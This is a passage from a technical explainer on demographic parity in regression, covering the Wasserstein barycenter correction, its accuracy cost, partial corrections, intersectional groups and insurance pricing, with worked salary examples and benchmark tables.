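A linear program then finds the barycenter and the way to move each group to it that changes predictions least, with predictions restricted to bin midpoints. Everyone in a bin has the same prediction, so the correction sometimes has to split them at random between new bins. The steps after the noise is added don't use the individual records, so they can't weaken the privacy guarantee. The base model must also be trained privately.

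Xian and colleagues assume that predictions and outcomes lie in an interval no longer than 1. With high probability, the corrected model's squared error then exceeds that of the best fair predictor by at most an amount on the order of

√(kK/n) + kK/(nε) + 1/k + E|f − f*|,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here n is the whole sample, K is the number of groups, and f is the base model. The terms are the errors from sampling, from the privacy noise, from rounding to bins, and from the base model. More bins reduce the rounding error but leave fewer people in each bin, which makes the sampling and noise errors worse. When the privacy noise is small, the best number of bins grows like the cube root of n. By that rule a sample of 8,000 would need about 20 bins, though the constant factor depends on the data.

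The bound on the KS distance has terms for sampling and noise but none for rounding. Using fewer bins therefore always helps fairness, and with a single bin everyone receives the same prediction. The user can also allow a KS distance of up to α from the start. Xian and colleagues found that a positive α can work better than α = 0 when the sample or ε is small, because aiming for exact parity then means fitting the noise.

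The privacy noise matters little once every group has more than about k/ε² people. With k = 36 bins, that is 36 people when ε is 1 but 3,600 when ε is 0.1. In the law school data that Xian and colleagues used, the smallest group had 628 people for fitting the correction. The results changed little with ε until it was very small or the number of bins was very large. When ε was 0.1, 36 bins almost always gave better results than 60. The researchers applied the correction to the true outcomes instead of a model's predictions, so these experiments tested the correction alone. They also warn that choosing k and α by trying them out on private data can violate privacy.

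### Several sensitive attributes

An organization may want parity for both sex and race. The most direct approach is to merge the attributes into one, with a separate group for each combination, or intersection, and apply the ordinary correction. This gives parity between all the intersections, but the number of groups grows quickly. Suppose six yes-or-no attributes each divide a sample of 20,000 unlabeled records evenly. Each attribute alone gives two groups of 10,000, for which the bound on the expected gap is 0.06. Merging all six gives 64 groups of about 312 people each, and the bound rises to 0.34. Real intersections vary in size, so some would be much smaller. If an intersection has no records, the algorithm can't compute a rank for a later applicant who belongs to it.

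Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2024), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, propose correcting for one attribute at a time. For example, the algorithm first corrects the predictions for sex, comparing all men with all women, and then corrects the results for race in the same way. Each step uses large groups. An analyst can also see what each step changes and correct more fully for one attribute than for another.

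Hu and colleagues claim that the order of the steps does not affect the final result. They argue that, on a line, a barycenter of barycenters is the barycenter of the whole. Suppose that four intersections of equal size have median predictions of 30, 40, 50 and 60. Averaging the first two and the last two gives 35 and 55, which average 45. Pairing 30 with 50 and 40 with 60 gives 40 and 50, which also average 45. The same holds at every rank, and for unequal groups if the weights are right.

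But the proof, in the supplement to *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, covers a different procedure from the algorithm that Hu and colleagues fit to data. The procedure in the proof starts from the distribution of predictions in each intersection, combines the sexes within each race, and then combines the races. Using it on data would require estimating the distribution in every intersection, which brings back the problem of small samples. The algorithm that Hu and colleagues fit uses only the distributions for whole groups, such as all women, and its result can depend on the order.

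Correcting for sex and age one after the other can give different results depending on the order. Suppose there are equal numbers of young men, older men, young women and older women. Predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both men and women, so there is already parity for sex. Young men have the upper half of the men's predictions and older men have the lower half, while age makes no difference among women. The lowest quarter of the young group consists entirely of women, because no young man is below 50. The lowest quarter of the older group is two thirds men and one third women. Correcting for age gives both quarters the same low predictions, so a third of all women now receive them, compared with a sixth of all men, and parity for sex no longer holds. Correcting for sex last would restore it.

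Parity for each attribute separately does not ensure parity between their intersections. Suppose young men and older women have predictions near 60, and older men and young women have predictions near 40. Among men, half the predictions are near 60 and half near 40, and the same is true of women, young people and older people. A sequential correction leaves these predictions unchanged, yet the KS distance between young men and young women is 1. Hu and colleagues measure unfairness by adding the gaps for each attribute alone, so their measure would be zero here.

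Their experiments therefore can't show whether the method achieves parity between intersections, though it can work well for single attributes. On census records of about 600,000 people, correcting income predictions for sex and race reduced the total unfairness from 0.378 to 0.019, so the later step can't have undone much of the earlier one. The method did less well on a data set with ten attributes and only 4,464 records, where the total after correction was still 1.05.

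The order also matters if the organization stops partway. In the census data, correcting for race alone raised the predicted incomes of women in the minority group but lowered those of other women. Hu and colleagues point out that these other women might therefore object to starting with race, since they would gain only if the correction for sex followed.

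## What the guarantee gives people and what it leaves open

Demographic parity gives every group the same selection rate at any cutoff. In the salary example, group A's predictions run from 20 to 40 and group B's from 30 to 70, so a cutoff of 50 selects half of B and nobody from A. After the correction, both groups run from 27.5 to 62.5, and the same cutoff selects about 36% of each. When the correction is fitted to data, the rates match approximately, within the bounds given earlier.

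The barycenter correction also gives the same prediction to people with the same within-group rank, which demographic parity alone does not require. But people who started with the same prediction can end up with very different ones. A prediction of 35 is at rank 3/4 in A but only at rank 1/8 in B, so the A member moves to 53.75 and the B member to about 31.9. Someone who trusts the original predictions as a measure of merit will object. The correction is easier to defend if those predictions understate A's merit and rank is a better guide to it.

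### Errors in the ranking survive

The correction keeps the order within each group, including any mistakes the base model made, and it can make those mistakes larger. Suppose the model's predictions are too low for members of A who took a career break, and one of them gets 25 instead of 35. That person then has rank 1/4 instead of 3/4, and the corrected prediction is 36.25 instead of 53.75. The error grows from 10 to 17.5 because the correction stretches A's distribution. An error in B would shrink, because the correction compresses B's distribution.

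A bias against the whole group, such as one that lowers every A member's prediction by 5, doesn't change ranks within A. The correction removes A's disadvantage relative to B, but because A has a weight of 25% in the barycenter, everyone in both groups receives a prediction 1.25 lower than they would without the bias.

Parity is therefore not evidence that a model ranks people well. A model could rank the members of group B by merit and those of group A at random and still satisfy parity exactly. The best candidates in group A would then have the same chance of selection as the worst.

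### Gains, losses and leveling down

Under squared loss, the correction leaves the population average unchanged, so when one group's average rises, another's falls. In the salary example, A's average rises by 15 and B's falls by 5.

The correction can move a person's prediction in the opposite direction from their group's average. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, corrected the predicted probability that a driver will make an insurance claim. Young drivers claimed more often than others, so the correction lowered their average. With logistic regression as the base model, a young driver's prediction fell from 5% to 3.61%, but another's rose from 20% to 21.82%. The second prediction rose because older drivers at the same rank within their own group had even higher predictions.

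A common objection to equality is that we can achieve it by making the better-off worse off without helping anybody. The philosopher Temkin notes that Derek Parfit named this the leveling-down objection in a 1991 lecture, although opponents of egalitarianism had used it long before.

If the predictions are themselves the benefit, as salaries are, the barycenter correction cannot level down in this strict sense, because any loss comes with a gain for somebody else, but decisions based on the predictions can. Suppose a promotion requires a prediction above 65. Before the correction, one in eight B members qualifies and nobody in A does. Afterward the highest prediction is 62.5, so nobody qualifies, and B has lost while A has gained nothing. With a cutoff of 25, everyone in B passes both before and after, and the quarter of A who used to fail now pass. If the employer instead has a fixed number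 of promotions and gives them to the people with the highest corrected predictions, each group receives them in proportion to its size, and leveling down does not occur.

The correction can also level down accuracy. The regression function f* is the most accurate predictor for each group, so moving away from it makes predictions less accurate in both. An employee may not mind a salary prediction that is too high, but a patient needs an accurate estimate of risk. A correction that overstates risk in one group and understates it in the other can harm both.

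Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so leveling down is better in one respect but can be worse overall, and nobody has to recommend it. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) argues that this reply is inadequate. Others defend equality by pointing to how the inequality arose. If discrimination raised B's salaries at A's expense, B's members lose only what they had no claim to. This defense needs evidence about the past, which the definition of parity does not supply. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) observe that people who propose fairness criteria typically emphasize their mathematical properties and rarely explain the moral assumptions behind them.

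*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests changing the requirement to equal expected benefits, provided that no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness rule. (The text says "better off", but the argument needs "worse off".) In the salary example, raising A to B's original distribution would meet this condition, but it would be less accurate than the barycenter correction and would raise the average salary from 45 to 50. An employer with a fixed budget could not meet the condition, because equalizing the averages would require lowering B's.

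### Calibration and error rates

A prediction is calibrated within groups if people can take it at face value whichever group it concerns: among the members of a group who receive the prediction q, the average outcome is q. When average outcomes differ between groups, no predictor can satisfy both this condition and demographic parity. To see why, suppose that a predictor g satisfies both. Averaging the calibration condition over all the predictions in group s gives

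E[g | S = s] = E[Y | S = s],

where Y is the outcome. Parity makes the left side the same for every group, so the right side must be the same too, which contradicts the assumption that average outcomes differ. In the salary example, the corrected predictions average 45 in both groups, but actual salaries average 30 in A and 50 in B.

The conflict remains even if calibration is weakened slightly to a criterion called sufficiency. Sufficiency implies that a prediction of q goes with the same average outcome, m(q), in every group, but m(q) need not equal q. Under parity, every group has the same distribution of predictions, so the average of m(q) is also the same in every group. That average is the group's average outcome, so both criteria can hold only if the groups have equal average outcomes.

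Equal error rates do not follow from parity either. Suppose 50% of A's loan applicants and 80% of B's would repay, and a lender with perfect foresight must accept half of each group. The lender accepts every A applicant who would repay, but only 62.5% of the B applicants who would. More generally, let r be the share of a group who would repay, t the acceptance rate among them, and w the acceptance rate among those who would default. The group's overall acceptance rate is

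w + r(t − w).

If t and w are the same in both groups but r differs, the overall acceptance rates can be equal only when t = w. The lender would then accept people who would repay and people who would default at the same rate, so its decisions would not help it tell them apart.

For numerical predictions, the correction can likewise add more error in one group than in the other. In the salary example, A's predictions move three times as far as B's at every rank, so their average squared movement is nine times as large. When two groups differ in size, the smaller one always has more added error per person.

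Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, construct a predictor that satisfies parity and adds the same error in each group, using a person's features but not their group. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 live in the north, the rest live in the south, and within each region the two groups have the same distribution of features. The predictor treats all northerners as members of group 1 and all southerners as members of group 2. It ranks people within their region by E[Y | X], the average outcome given features alone, and moves both regions' distributions of E[Y | X] to their equal-weight barycenter.

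Northern and southern predictions then have the same distribution, so parity holds no matter how the groups are split between the regions. Equal weights also place the barycenter equally far from both regions' distributions, so the average squared change in predictions is the same for both groups. The general construction compares how common each combination of features is in the two groups. Where a combination is equally common in both, the prediction stays at E[Y | X].

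The two groups' actual errors can still differ, because Chzhen and Schreuder measure error as the distance from E[Y | X] rather than from the observed outcome. They also advise against using the predictor in practice, because it effectively estimates each person's group. A member of a disadvantaged minority who resembles the majority is therefore treated like the majority and may end up worse off. They prefer a correction that uses the actual group, which is not always legal.

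### Where the difference between groups comes from

Parity, calibration and error rates measure gaps between groups but don't show where the gaps come from. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) traces the gap to its sources for linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of the features. The paper measures the gap by the unfairness U, the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein-2 distances from the groups' prediction distributions to their barycenter. If the features are normally distributed within each group, U is the variance across groups of the mean prediction plus the variance across groups of the predictions' standard deviation.

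Suppose a model predicts a salary of 20, plus 2 for each year of experience, plus 6 for members of group 2. The groups are the same size. Experience averages 10 years in group 1, with a standard deviation of 3, and 12 years in group 2, with a standard deviation of 5. Predictions then average 40 and 50, with standard deviations of 6 and 10, and U is 29. It has four parts:

- 9 comes directly from the bonus for group 2.
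- 4 comes from the difference in average experience.
- 12 comes from the interaction between these, because both favor group 2.
- 4 comes from the difference in spread.

Deleting the bonus removes the first and third parts and leaves U at 8. If the model instead deducted 4 from group 2's salaries, this would exactly cancel that group's advantage in average experience, and U would be 4. Deleting the sensitive attribute from that model would raise U from 4 to 8.

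Tierny and colleagues tested linear models on three data sets. The table gives the average KS distance between groups for the full model, a model without the sensitive attribute, and a version of the barycenter correction that assumes normal distributions.

| Prediction | Full model | Attribute removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Law students' grades | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
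| Intensive-care patients' blood pressure | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Removing the attribute helped greatly only on the law student data, while the correction reduced the gap on all three datasets. The correction raised the typical prediction error from 0.15 to 0.19 on the crime data and hardly changed it on the other two.

This decomposition is arithmetic and does not show which differences are acceptable. Group 2's extra experience might justify higher pay, or it might result from discrimination in hiring. The barycenter correction removes the whole difference in either case.

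Causal criteria are meant to separate the two. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its distribution would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, illustrate this by predicting a student's grade. They assume that each student has an underlying ability, with the same distribution among boys and girls. Coursework depends on ability, gender and chance, and the later grade depends on the coursework. To find what the prediction for a girl would have been had she been a boy, we infer her ability from her coursework and gender, draw new coursework from boys of the same ability, and compute the prediction again.

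Under these assumptions, Generali Lince and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity at each level of ability, which is stricter than overall parity. Suppose half of each gender has high ability, and a model predicts 80 for high-ability boys and low-ability girls but 60 for low-ability boys and high-ability girls. Boys and girls have the same distribution of predictions, so the ordinary correction changes nothing, even though a high-ability girl would have received 20 points more as a boy.

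The most accurate counterfactually fair predictor under squared loss applies the barycenter formula separately at each level of ability, so it ranks a student only among others of the same gender and ability. Since ability is continuous, the estimator divides it into intervals and corrects within each one. Wider intervals mix students of more varied ability, but narrower ones contain fewer records. With the best interval width, the bound on unfairness shrinks roughly like n^(−1/3) for n records, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

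Nobody observes ability, so the method assumes a known formula that recovers it from coursework and gender. If the formula underestimates girls' ability, the correction compares girls with boys of lower ability, and its guarantee no longer has the intended meaning. The method also assumes that ability has the same distribution in both groups, which makes counterfactual fairness imply overall parity. Ordinary demographic parity needs neither assumption, but it can't distinguish a difference in ability from an effect of discrimination.

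### Insurance pricing

In insurance, choosing between parity and calibration means deciding whether one group should subsidize another. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, distinguish actuarial fairness from solidarity. Under actuarial fairness, premiums match expected losses, so each group pays for its own claims. Solidarity requires premiums to have similar distributions across protected groups, even if one group then subsidizes another. If the groups' average losses differ, an insurer cannot fully achieve both. The barycenter correction serves solidarity, and Côté and colleagues use the term "corrective premium" for the most accurate premium that enforces parity.

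A study of about 768,000 insured vehicles in Québec treated the driver's credit score as the sensitive attribute. Compared with a premium that controls for credit score, so that the other variables reflect only their own effects on risk, leaving the score out would give most policyholders a modest rebate but could overcharge a vulnerable minority by 15% to 30%. This is because the other variables would partly stand in for the missing score.

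In the motor insurance data that Charpentier and colleagues used, 8.67% of drivers made a claim (8.94% of men and 8.20% of women). Raising all women's predictions by about 6% and lowering all men's by about 3% would equalize the averages but not the distributions. The barycenter correction equalizes both. With logistic regression, it changed a 10% prediction to 9.83% for a man and 10.38% for a woman. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it changed the same prediction to 8.92% for a man and 12.80% for a woman. Two drivers with the same estimated risk therefore pay different premiums because of their sex, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the base model.

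The correction preserves the average, so total premiums still cover expected claims as long as the customers stay the same. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) warns that cross-subsidies can make an insurer less competitive. Suppose women leave for cheaper insurers until 80% of the remaining customers are men, up from 64%, and those who stay are otherwise typical of their sex. The expected claim rate rises to about 8.79%, but the premiums are still based on 8.67%. Irish private health insurers must charge everyone in a plan the same premium, so a competitor can't offer low-risk customers a discount within a plan. The system also relies on a risk equalization scheme that compensates insurers whose members cost more.

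Insurers usually set premiums for classes of customers rather than individuals. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) study surcharges on some classes and rebates for others that cancel out on average. They calculate how far premiums must depart from individual risk to produce a given average change for each protected group. The size of this departure depends on how the groups are distributed across the classes. It can differ greatly between two classifications even if a single overall measure shows the same difference in group composition between their classes.

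In long-term insurance, premiums also depend on the age at which a customer joins, and groups may join at different ages. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) argues that full parity would require altering people's ages, which raises its own fairness concerns. Its procedure instead guarantees parity among customers who join at the same age.

### Which groups and which population

Demographic parity protects only the groups that someone has named. Generali Lince and colleagues warn that it is open to gerrymandering, where a model satisfies parity for the chosen groups but treats some subgroup badly. The earlier example of sex and age showed how this can happen at intersections. The correction can also widen a gap that nobody has measured. If predictions for immigrants in A average 4 below those for A's other members, stretching A's distribution increases the gap to 7.

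The guarantee also applies to only one population. Hansen and colleagues point out that an insurer's current customers may differ from the prospective customers a regulator wants to protect, so surcharges and rebates that cancel out in one population may not do so in the other. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) raises the same problem in hiring, where the relevant population might be a company's own applicants or everyone who applies for similar jobs. A company with a long history of discrimination may receive few applications from the group it used to reject. A correction fitted to its applicants would equalize selection rates among those who still apply, but would not help people who stay away because of the company's reputation.

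## What parity costs in accuracy and what a partial correction saves

Exact parity raises the expected squared error of the best predictor by U, the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein-2 distances from the groups' original distributions to their barycenter. This follows from the 2020 theorem, in which U is the squared distance between the regression function f* and the closest fair predictor. Chzhen and Schreuder point out that error and unfairness are therefore in the same units, so we can calculate how much the error rises when we remove any given share of the unfairness.

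### The cost formula

For two groups, U has a simple form. At each rank, the correction replaces two values with their weighted average. The weighted average squared distance from two values to their mean is p₁p₂ times the squared gap between them, where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares. Averaging over all ranks gives

U = p₁p₂ W₂²(ν₁, ν₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the groups' distributions of f*. In the salary example, group A is 25% of people and runs evenly from 20 to 40, while group B runs evenly from 30 to 70. The gap between them at rank u is 10 + 20u, and its average square is about 433.3. The cost of parity is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 × 433.3 = 81.25. With more than two groups, U is the sum of the same expression over every pair of groups.

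If both distributions are normal, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the prediction at a given rank is m + σz, where z is the standard normal value at that rank. The gap is then (m₁ − m₂) + (σ₁ − σ₂)z. Since z averages zero and z² averages one,

W₂² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

The same formula works for any two distributions that differ only in location and scale, as those of A and B do. Their means differ by 20 and their standard deviations by about 5.8, so 75 of the 81.25 comes from the difference in means and 6.25 from the difference in spread.

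The product p₁p₂ is largest when the groups are equal in size. If A were only 2% of the population and the gap stayed the same, the average squared movement across the whole population would be about 8.5 instead of 81.25, but the average for A's members would rise from 243.75 to about 416.

Whether 81.25 is a lot depends on how predictable salaries are. If the variance of salaries among people with the same features and group is 100, parity raises the squared error from 100 to 181.25, an increase of 81%. If that variance is 1,000, the increase is only 8%. Predicting the overall average for everyone satisfies parity, so U can't exceed the variance of f*, which is 183.3 in the example. Parity therefore loses 44% of the variation that f* explains.

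This assumes that each group's weight in the barycenter is its share of the population. Chzhen and Schreuder also consider equal weights, which move both groups toward a midpoint, and weights inversely proportional to group size, which move the majority toward the minority. In the salary example, equal weights would put everyone between 25 and 55, lower the average salary from 45 to 40, and add 108.3 to the mean squared error. Inverse weights would put everyone between 22.5 and 47.5, lower the average to 35, and add 189.6, which is worse than predicting 45 for everybody. A government or employer might still prefer such weights if it thinks the majority should do more of the adjusting, but the extra error comes from that choice and not from parity.

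### A lower bound that needs only the outcomes

A cruder bound on the cost does not require knowing f*. Take any predictor that satisfies parity, and let e_A and e_B be its root-mean-square errors in the two groups, measured against actual outcomes. In each group, the predictor pairs outcomes with predictions from the common distribution, so its error is at least the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two. By the triangle inequality,

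e_A + e_B ≥ W₂(Y_A, Y_B) ≥ |E[Y_A] − E[Y_B]|,

where Y_A and Y_B are the outcomes in each group. Average salaries in the example are 30 and 50, so the two errors must add up to at least 20, and at least one group must have an error of 10 or more. More data, better features or a different training method can't change this, and neither can hiding the group from the model.

The bound also covers approximate parity. If the two groups' predictions may differ by a Wasserstein-2 distance of up to ε, the sum of the errors must be at least W₂(Y_A, Y_B) − ε. With ε = 5, the errors in the example must add up to at least 15.

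### The 2020 benchmarks

Chzhen and colleagues tested the full correction on five data sets. They randomly split each into 70% for training and 30% for testing, repeated this 30 times, and averaged the results. The table shows the results for random forests, which were the most accurate of their three kinds of base model on four of the data sets.

| Prediction (sensitive attribute) | Squared error before | Squared error after | Rise | KS before | KS after |
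|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities (race) | 0.020 | 0.033 | 65% | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Law students' grades (race) | 0.046 | 0.064 | 39% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Grades in a US youth survey (race) | 0.055 | 0.070 | 27% | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' final grades (gender) | 3.59 | 4.18 | 16% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| University students' first-semester grades (gender) | 1.31 | 1.49 | 14% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

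The correction reduced the KS distance more than any competing method, but was usually less accurate. Compared with the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which imposes parity during training, its error was about 12% higher on average and its KS distance about 53% lower. These numbers don't show that either method is better, because the two methods made different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

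The crime result agrees well with the formula for the increase in mean squared error. The data set has 970 communities in one group, with an average crime rate of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1,024 in the other, with an average of 0.13. Since f* has the same group averages as the outcomes, the difference in means alone should raise the error by about 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012. The measured increase was 0.013.

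The law school result does not fit. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of the grades, which was 0 to 1. No gap between two such predictions exceeds 1, so the squared gap is never larger than the gap itself, and W₂² is at most W₁. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, which can't exceed the KS distance on an interval of length 1. Therefore

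U ≤ p₁p₂ × KS.

About 84.6% of the students were White, so the limit is 0.846 × 0.154 × 0.11, or about 0.014. The measured rise was 0.018.

Even 0.014 is far too high an estimate of how much parity would increase the mean squared error. The increase would be that large only if about a tenth of one group had predictions at the very bottom of the scale while the corresponding tenth of the other group had predictions at the very top. If the predictions were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, a KS distance of 0.11 would mean a difference in means of about 0.03, and parity would raise the error by about 0.0001.

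Most of the rise probably came from estimation and tuning instead. The formula is exact only for f*, and correcting an inaccurate base model can add more or less error than the formula predicts. Tuning may have contributed because Chzhen and colleagues kept all settings whose cross-validation error was within 10% of the best, then chose the one with the lowest KS distance. The corrected and uncorrected forests could therefore have different settings, and neither was necessarily the most accurate available.

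The KS distances also include sampling noise, because two samples from the same distribution never match exactly. With about 600 test communities in two nearly equal groups, a perfectly fair predictor would show a KS distance of about 0.07 by chance, so the corrected forest's 0.08 on the crime data is about as good as a test of that size can show. The Portuguese data set has only 649 pupils, so a test set has about 195, and chance alone should produce a KS distance of about 0.12 or more. The reported distance is surprisingly small at 0.02, possibly because the correction used the test pupils' own features, which it could do without knowing their grades.

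### Correcting part of the way

An organization that finds the full cost too high can move each prediction only part of the way to its corrected value. Suppose that it will accept a fraction a of the original unfairness U. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that the most accurate predictor is then

√a · f* + (1 − √a) · g*,

where g* is the fully corrected predictor. This partial correction leaves unfairness of aU and adds (1 − √a)²U to the squared error.

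If every prediction moves a fraction t = 1 − √a of the way to g*, its squared movement is t² times that of the full correction, so mean squared error rises by t²U. The gap between the groups at each rank shrinks to 1 − t = √a of its original size. Unfairness scales with the square of this gap, so it falls to aU.

To see why nothing else does better, take any predictor f with unfairness of at most aU, and let h be the result of applying the full barycenter correction to f. The root-mean-square distance between f and h is the square root of f's unfairness, so it is at most √a·√U. But h satisfies parity, so its distance from f* must be at least √U. If f were closer to f* than (1 − √a)√U, going from f* to h by way of f would be shorter than the smallest possible distance between f* and a fair predictor. (If f gives the same prediction to many people, h must break ties at random.)

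The table applies this to the salary example, where the full cost is 81.25 and the original KS distance is 0.75.

| Share of the way to the barycenter | Share of U removed | Share of the full cost | Added squared error | KS distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 6% | 5.1 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 20.3 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 94% | 56% | 45.7 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 99% | 81% | 65.8 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.25 | 0 |

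Moving each prediction halfway to the barycenter removes three quarters of the unfairness U and adds a quarter of the squared error that full parity would add. Removing half of U adds only about 8.6% of that error. The added error grows with the square of the distance moved, so each equal step adds more than the one before. At 90% of the way, removing one more unit of unfairness adds nine units of squared error.

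However, a partial correction may seem less effective to the people affected than it looks when measured by U, because removing three quarters of U only halves the gap at each rank. In the example, an A member at the median moves from 30 to 37.5 and a B member from 50 to 47.5, which leaves a gap of 10. With a cutoff of 50, this correction raises the share selected in A from 0% to 4.5% and lowers it in B from 50% to 43%, whereas a full correction would bring both to 36%. An organization that cares about selection rates should therefore check them directly.

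Chzhen and Schreuder prove that a small U guarantees small KS distances if the predictions have a bounded density. But their bound on these distances is proportional to the fourth root of U, so halving the bound requires cutting U by a factor of 16.

Partial corrections, like the full correction, preserve the order within each group, and with population shares as weights they preserve the overall average. They also form a Pareto frontier, meaning that no predictor has both a lower squared error and a lower U than a partial correction does. Choosing among them requires a judgment about how much accuracy to give up for a lower U.

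A predictor learned from data can't avoid this added error. Chzhen and Schreuder show that if a method reliably leaves at most a fraction a of U, its squared distance from f* is at least the larger of (1 − √a)²U and the error that any method would make in learning f* from the same sample. They also construct a method that matches this limit, up to a constant factor, for linear models with normally distributed features in which the groups differ only by a constant. In that setting, the learning error is roughly the noise variance times the combined number of features and groups, divided by the sample size. With a noise variance of 100, 48 features, two groups and 10,000 records, it is about 0.5. The learning error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, but the error added by parity stays the same.

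### Limits on the gap between groups

A fraction of U is a relative target, so it can leave a large gap if the original was very large. Wang and colleagues instead set an absolute limit, in the units of the prediction, on the distance between any two groups. They consider three distances: W₁ is the average absolute gap across ranks, W₂ is the root-mean-square gap, and W∞ is the largest gap at any rank. In the salary example these are 20, 20.8 and 30.

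With two groups and squared loss, the best predictor under each limit keeps the weighted average of the groups' quantile functions and changes only the gap between them:

- A W₂ limit multiplies every gap by the same number. This gives the partial correction of Chzhen and Schreuder.
- A W₁ limit subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets any gap smaller than that amount to zero.
- A W∞ limit reduces any gap above the limit to the limit, and leaves smaller gaps alone.

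The next table shows the gaps in the salary example when each distance must fall to half of its original value.

| Rank | Original gap | W₂ limit of 10.4 | W₁ limit of 10 | W∞ limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 3/4 | 25 | 12.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Added squared error | 0 | 20.3 | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| Share of U left | 100% | 25% | 31% | 48% |

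The W₁ limit brings the lowest-paid members of A level with their counterparts in B but leaves a gap of 20 at the top. The W∞ limit does nothing for the lowest quarter of A and concentrates on the highest-paid. It loses the least accuracy here, but only because halving the largest gap leaves much more of U. Its advantage is that it bounds the gap at every rank, whereas the other two limits allow a large gap at a few ranks if the gaps elsewhere are small.

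In simulations with 2,000 records and two groups, Wang and colleagues found that halving the allowed W₂ distance removed almost half of the distance on new data and reduced accuracy by about a quarter as much as exact parity did, as the formula predicts. In another simulation, where the groups differed mostly among people with high predictions, the W∞ limit left about 62% of ranks unchanged.

With three or more groups, these simple rules no longer apply, and a computer has to search for the best set of quantile functions. Wang and colleagues simulated three groups with population shares of 20%, 30% and 50%. When they halved the allowed distance, the smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's. The squared error was 1.14 with no reduction required, 1.78 with the distance halved and 3.67 under exact parity, so halving the distance avoided about 75% of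 the error that exact parity added.

### Equalizing only some people

An organization can also penalize unfairness instead of setting a limit on it. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) minimize the squared error plus λ times a measure of the difference between two groups' predictions, for models with and without access to group membership. If the measure is W₂² and the model has access, the result is again a partial correction. Each new prediction is a weighted average of the original prediction, with weight p₁p₂/(p₁p₂ + λ), and the fully corrected one. In the salary example, λ = 0.1875 moves everyone's prediction halfway to the full correction.

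Under a penalty on total variation distance, by contrast, it is best either to equalize two paired predictions completely or to leave both unchanged. This distance is the smallest share of each group left without an exact match when we pair the two groups' predictions, so moving two predictions closer does not reduce it unless they become equal. Both predictions move to their weighted average if p₁p₂ times the squared gap between them is at most λ, and otherwise stay the same.

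For example, suppose two equally large groups have predictions of 30, 40 and 50 and of 40, 60 and 80, and that λ is 50. Equalizing a pair is then worthwhile if the gap is at most about 14. The best pairing matches 40 with 40, which stay where they are, and 50 with 60, which both move to 55. The predictions of 30 and 80 are left unmatched and unchanged. Pairing by rank would be worse because the gaps would be 10, 20 and 30, and only the first is small enough to equalize. Moving halfway to the barycenter would give the first group 32.5, 45 and 57.5 and the second 37.5, 55 and 72.5, so everyone's prediction would change but nobody's would equal that of the person at the same rank in the other group.

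Generali Lince and colleagues call the W₂ penalty egalitarian, because everyone shares the adjustment, and the total-variation penalty sufficientarian, because it secures equality for a majority. The second label fits poorly, since sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. In the example, the person with the lowest prediction gets no adjustment because the gap to the remaining member of the other group is so large. The penalty can also treat similar people differently. Someone whose gap is just below the threshold may have their prediction changed a lot, while someone whose gap is just above it gets no change.

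Generali Lince and colleagues found experimentally that the W₂ penalty gave a better trade-off than the total-variation penalty, even when they measured fairness by total variation. If the distributions were known exactly, the total-variation penalty should do better on that measure, since each penalty produces the most accurate predictor for its own measure. The result must therefore reflect errors in estimation or in measuring total variation, which is difficult to measure because it depends on how finely the analyst bins the predictions.

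### Parity at chosen ranks or cutoffs

Some organizations use only part of the range of predictions. A firm that hires the top tenth of applicants may not care about parity near the bottom. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Charpentier, Denis and others that requires parity only at selected quantiles or score thresholds.

Suppose the employer in the salary example requires only that a common cutoff select one tenth of each group. The smallest increase in squared error comes from placing the cutoff at about 58.7. The top tenth of A, whose original predictions are between 38 and 40, move to just above the cutoff, and members of B with original predictions between 58.7 and 66 move to just below it. Everyone else keeps their original prediction. This adds about 12.1 to the squared error, or 15% of what full parity would add.

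The rest of the distributions barely change, so the KS distance falls only from 0.75 to 0.70. A second employer with a cutoff of 50 would still select one tenth of A and half of B. The correction also creates a gap of more than 20 between members of A whose original predictions were almost equal, if one was just below the top tenth and the other just inside it. Parity at one cutoff is therefore suitable when the cutoff is fixed in advance and the predictions have no other use.

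### Measured costs in 2026

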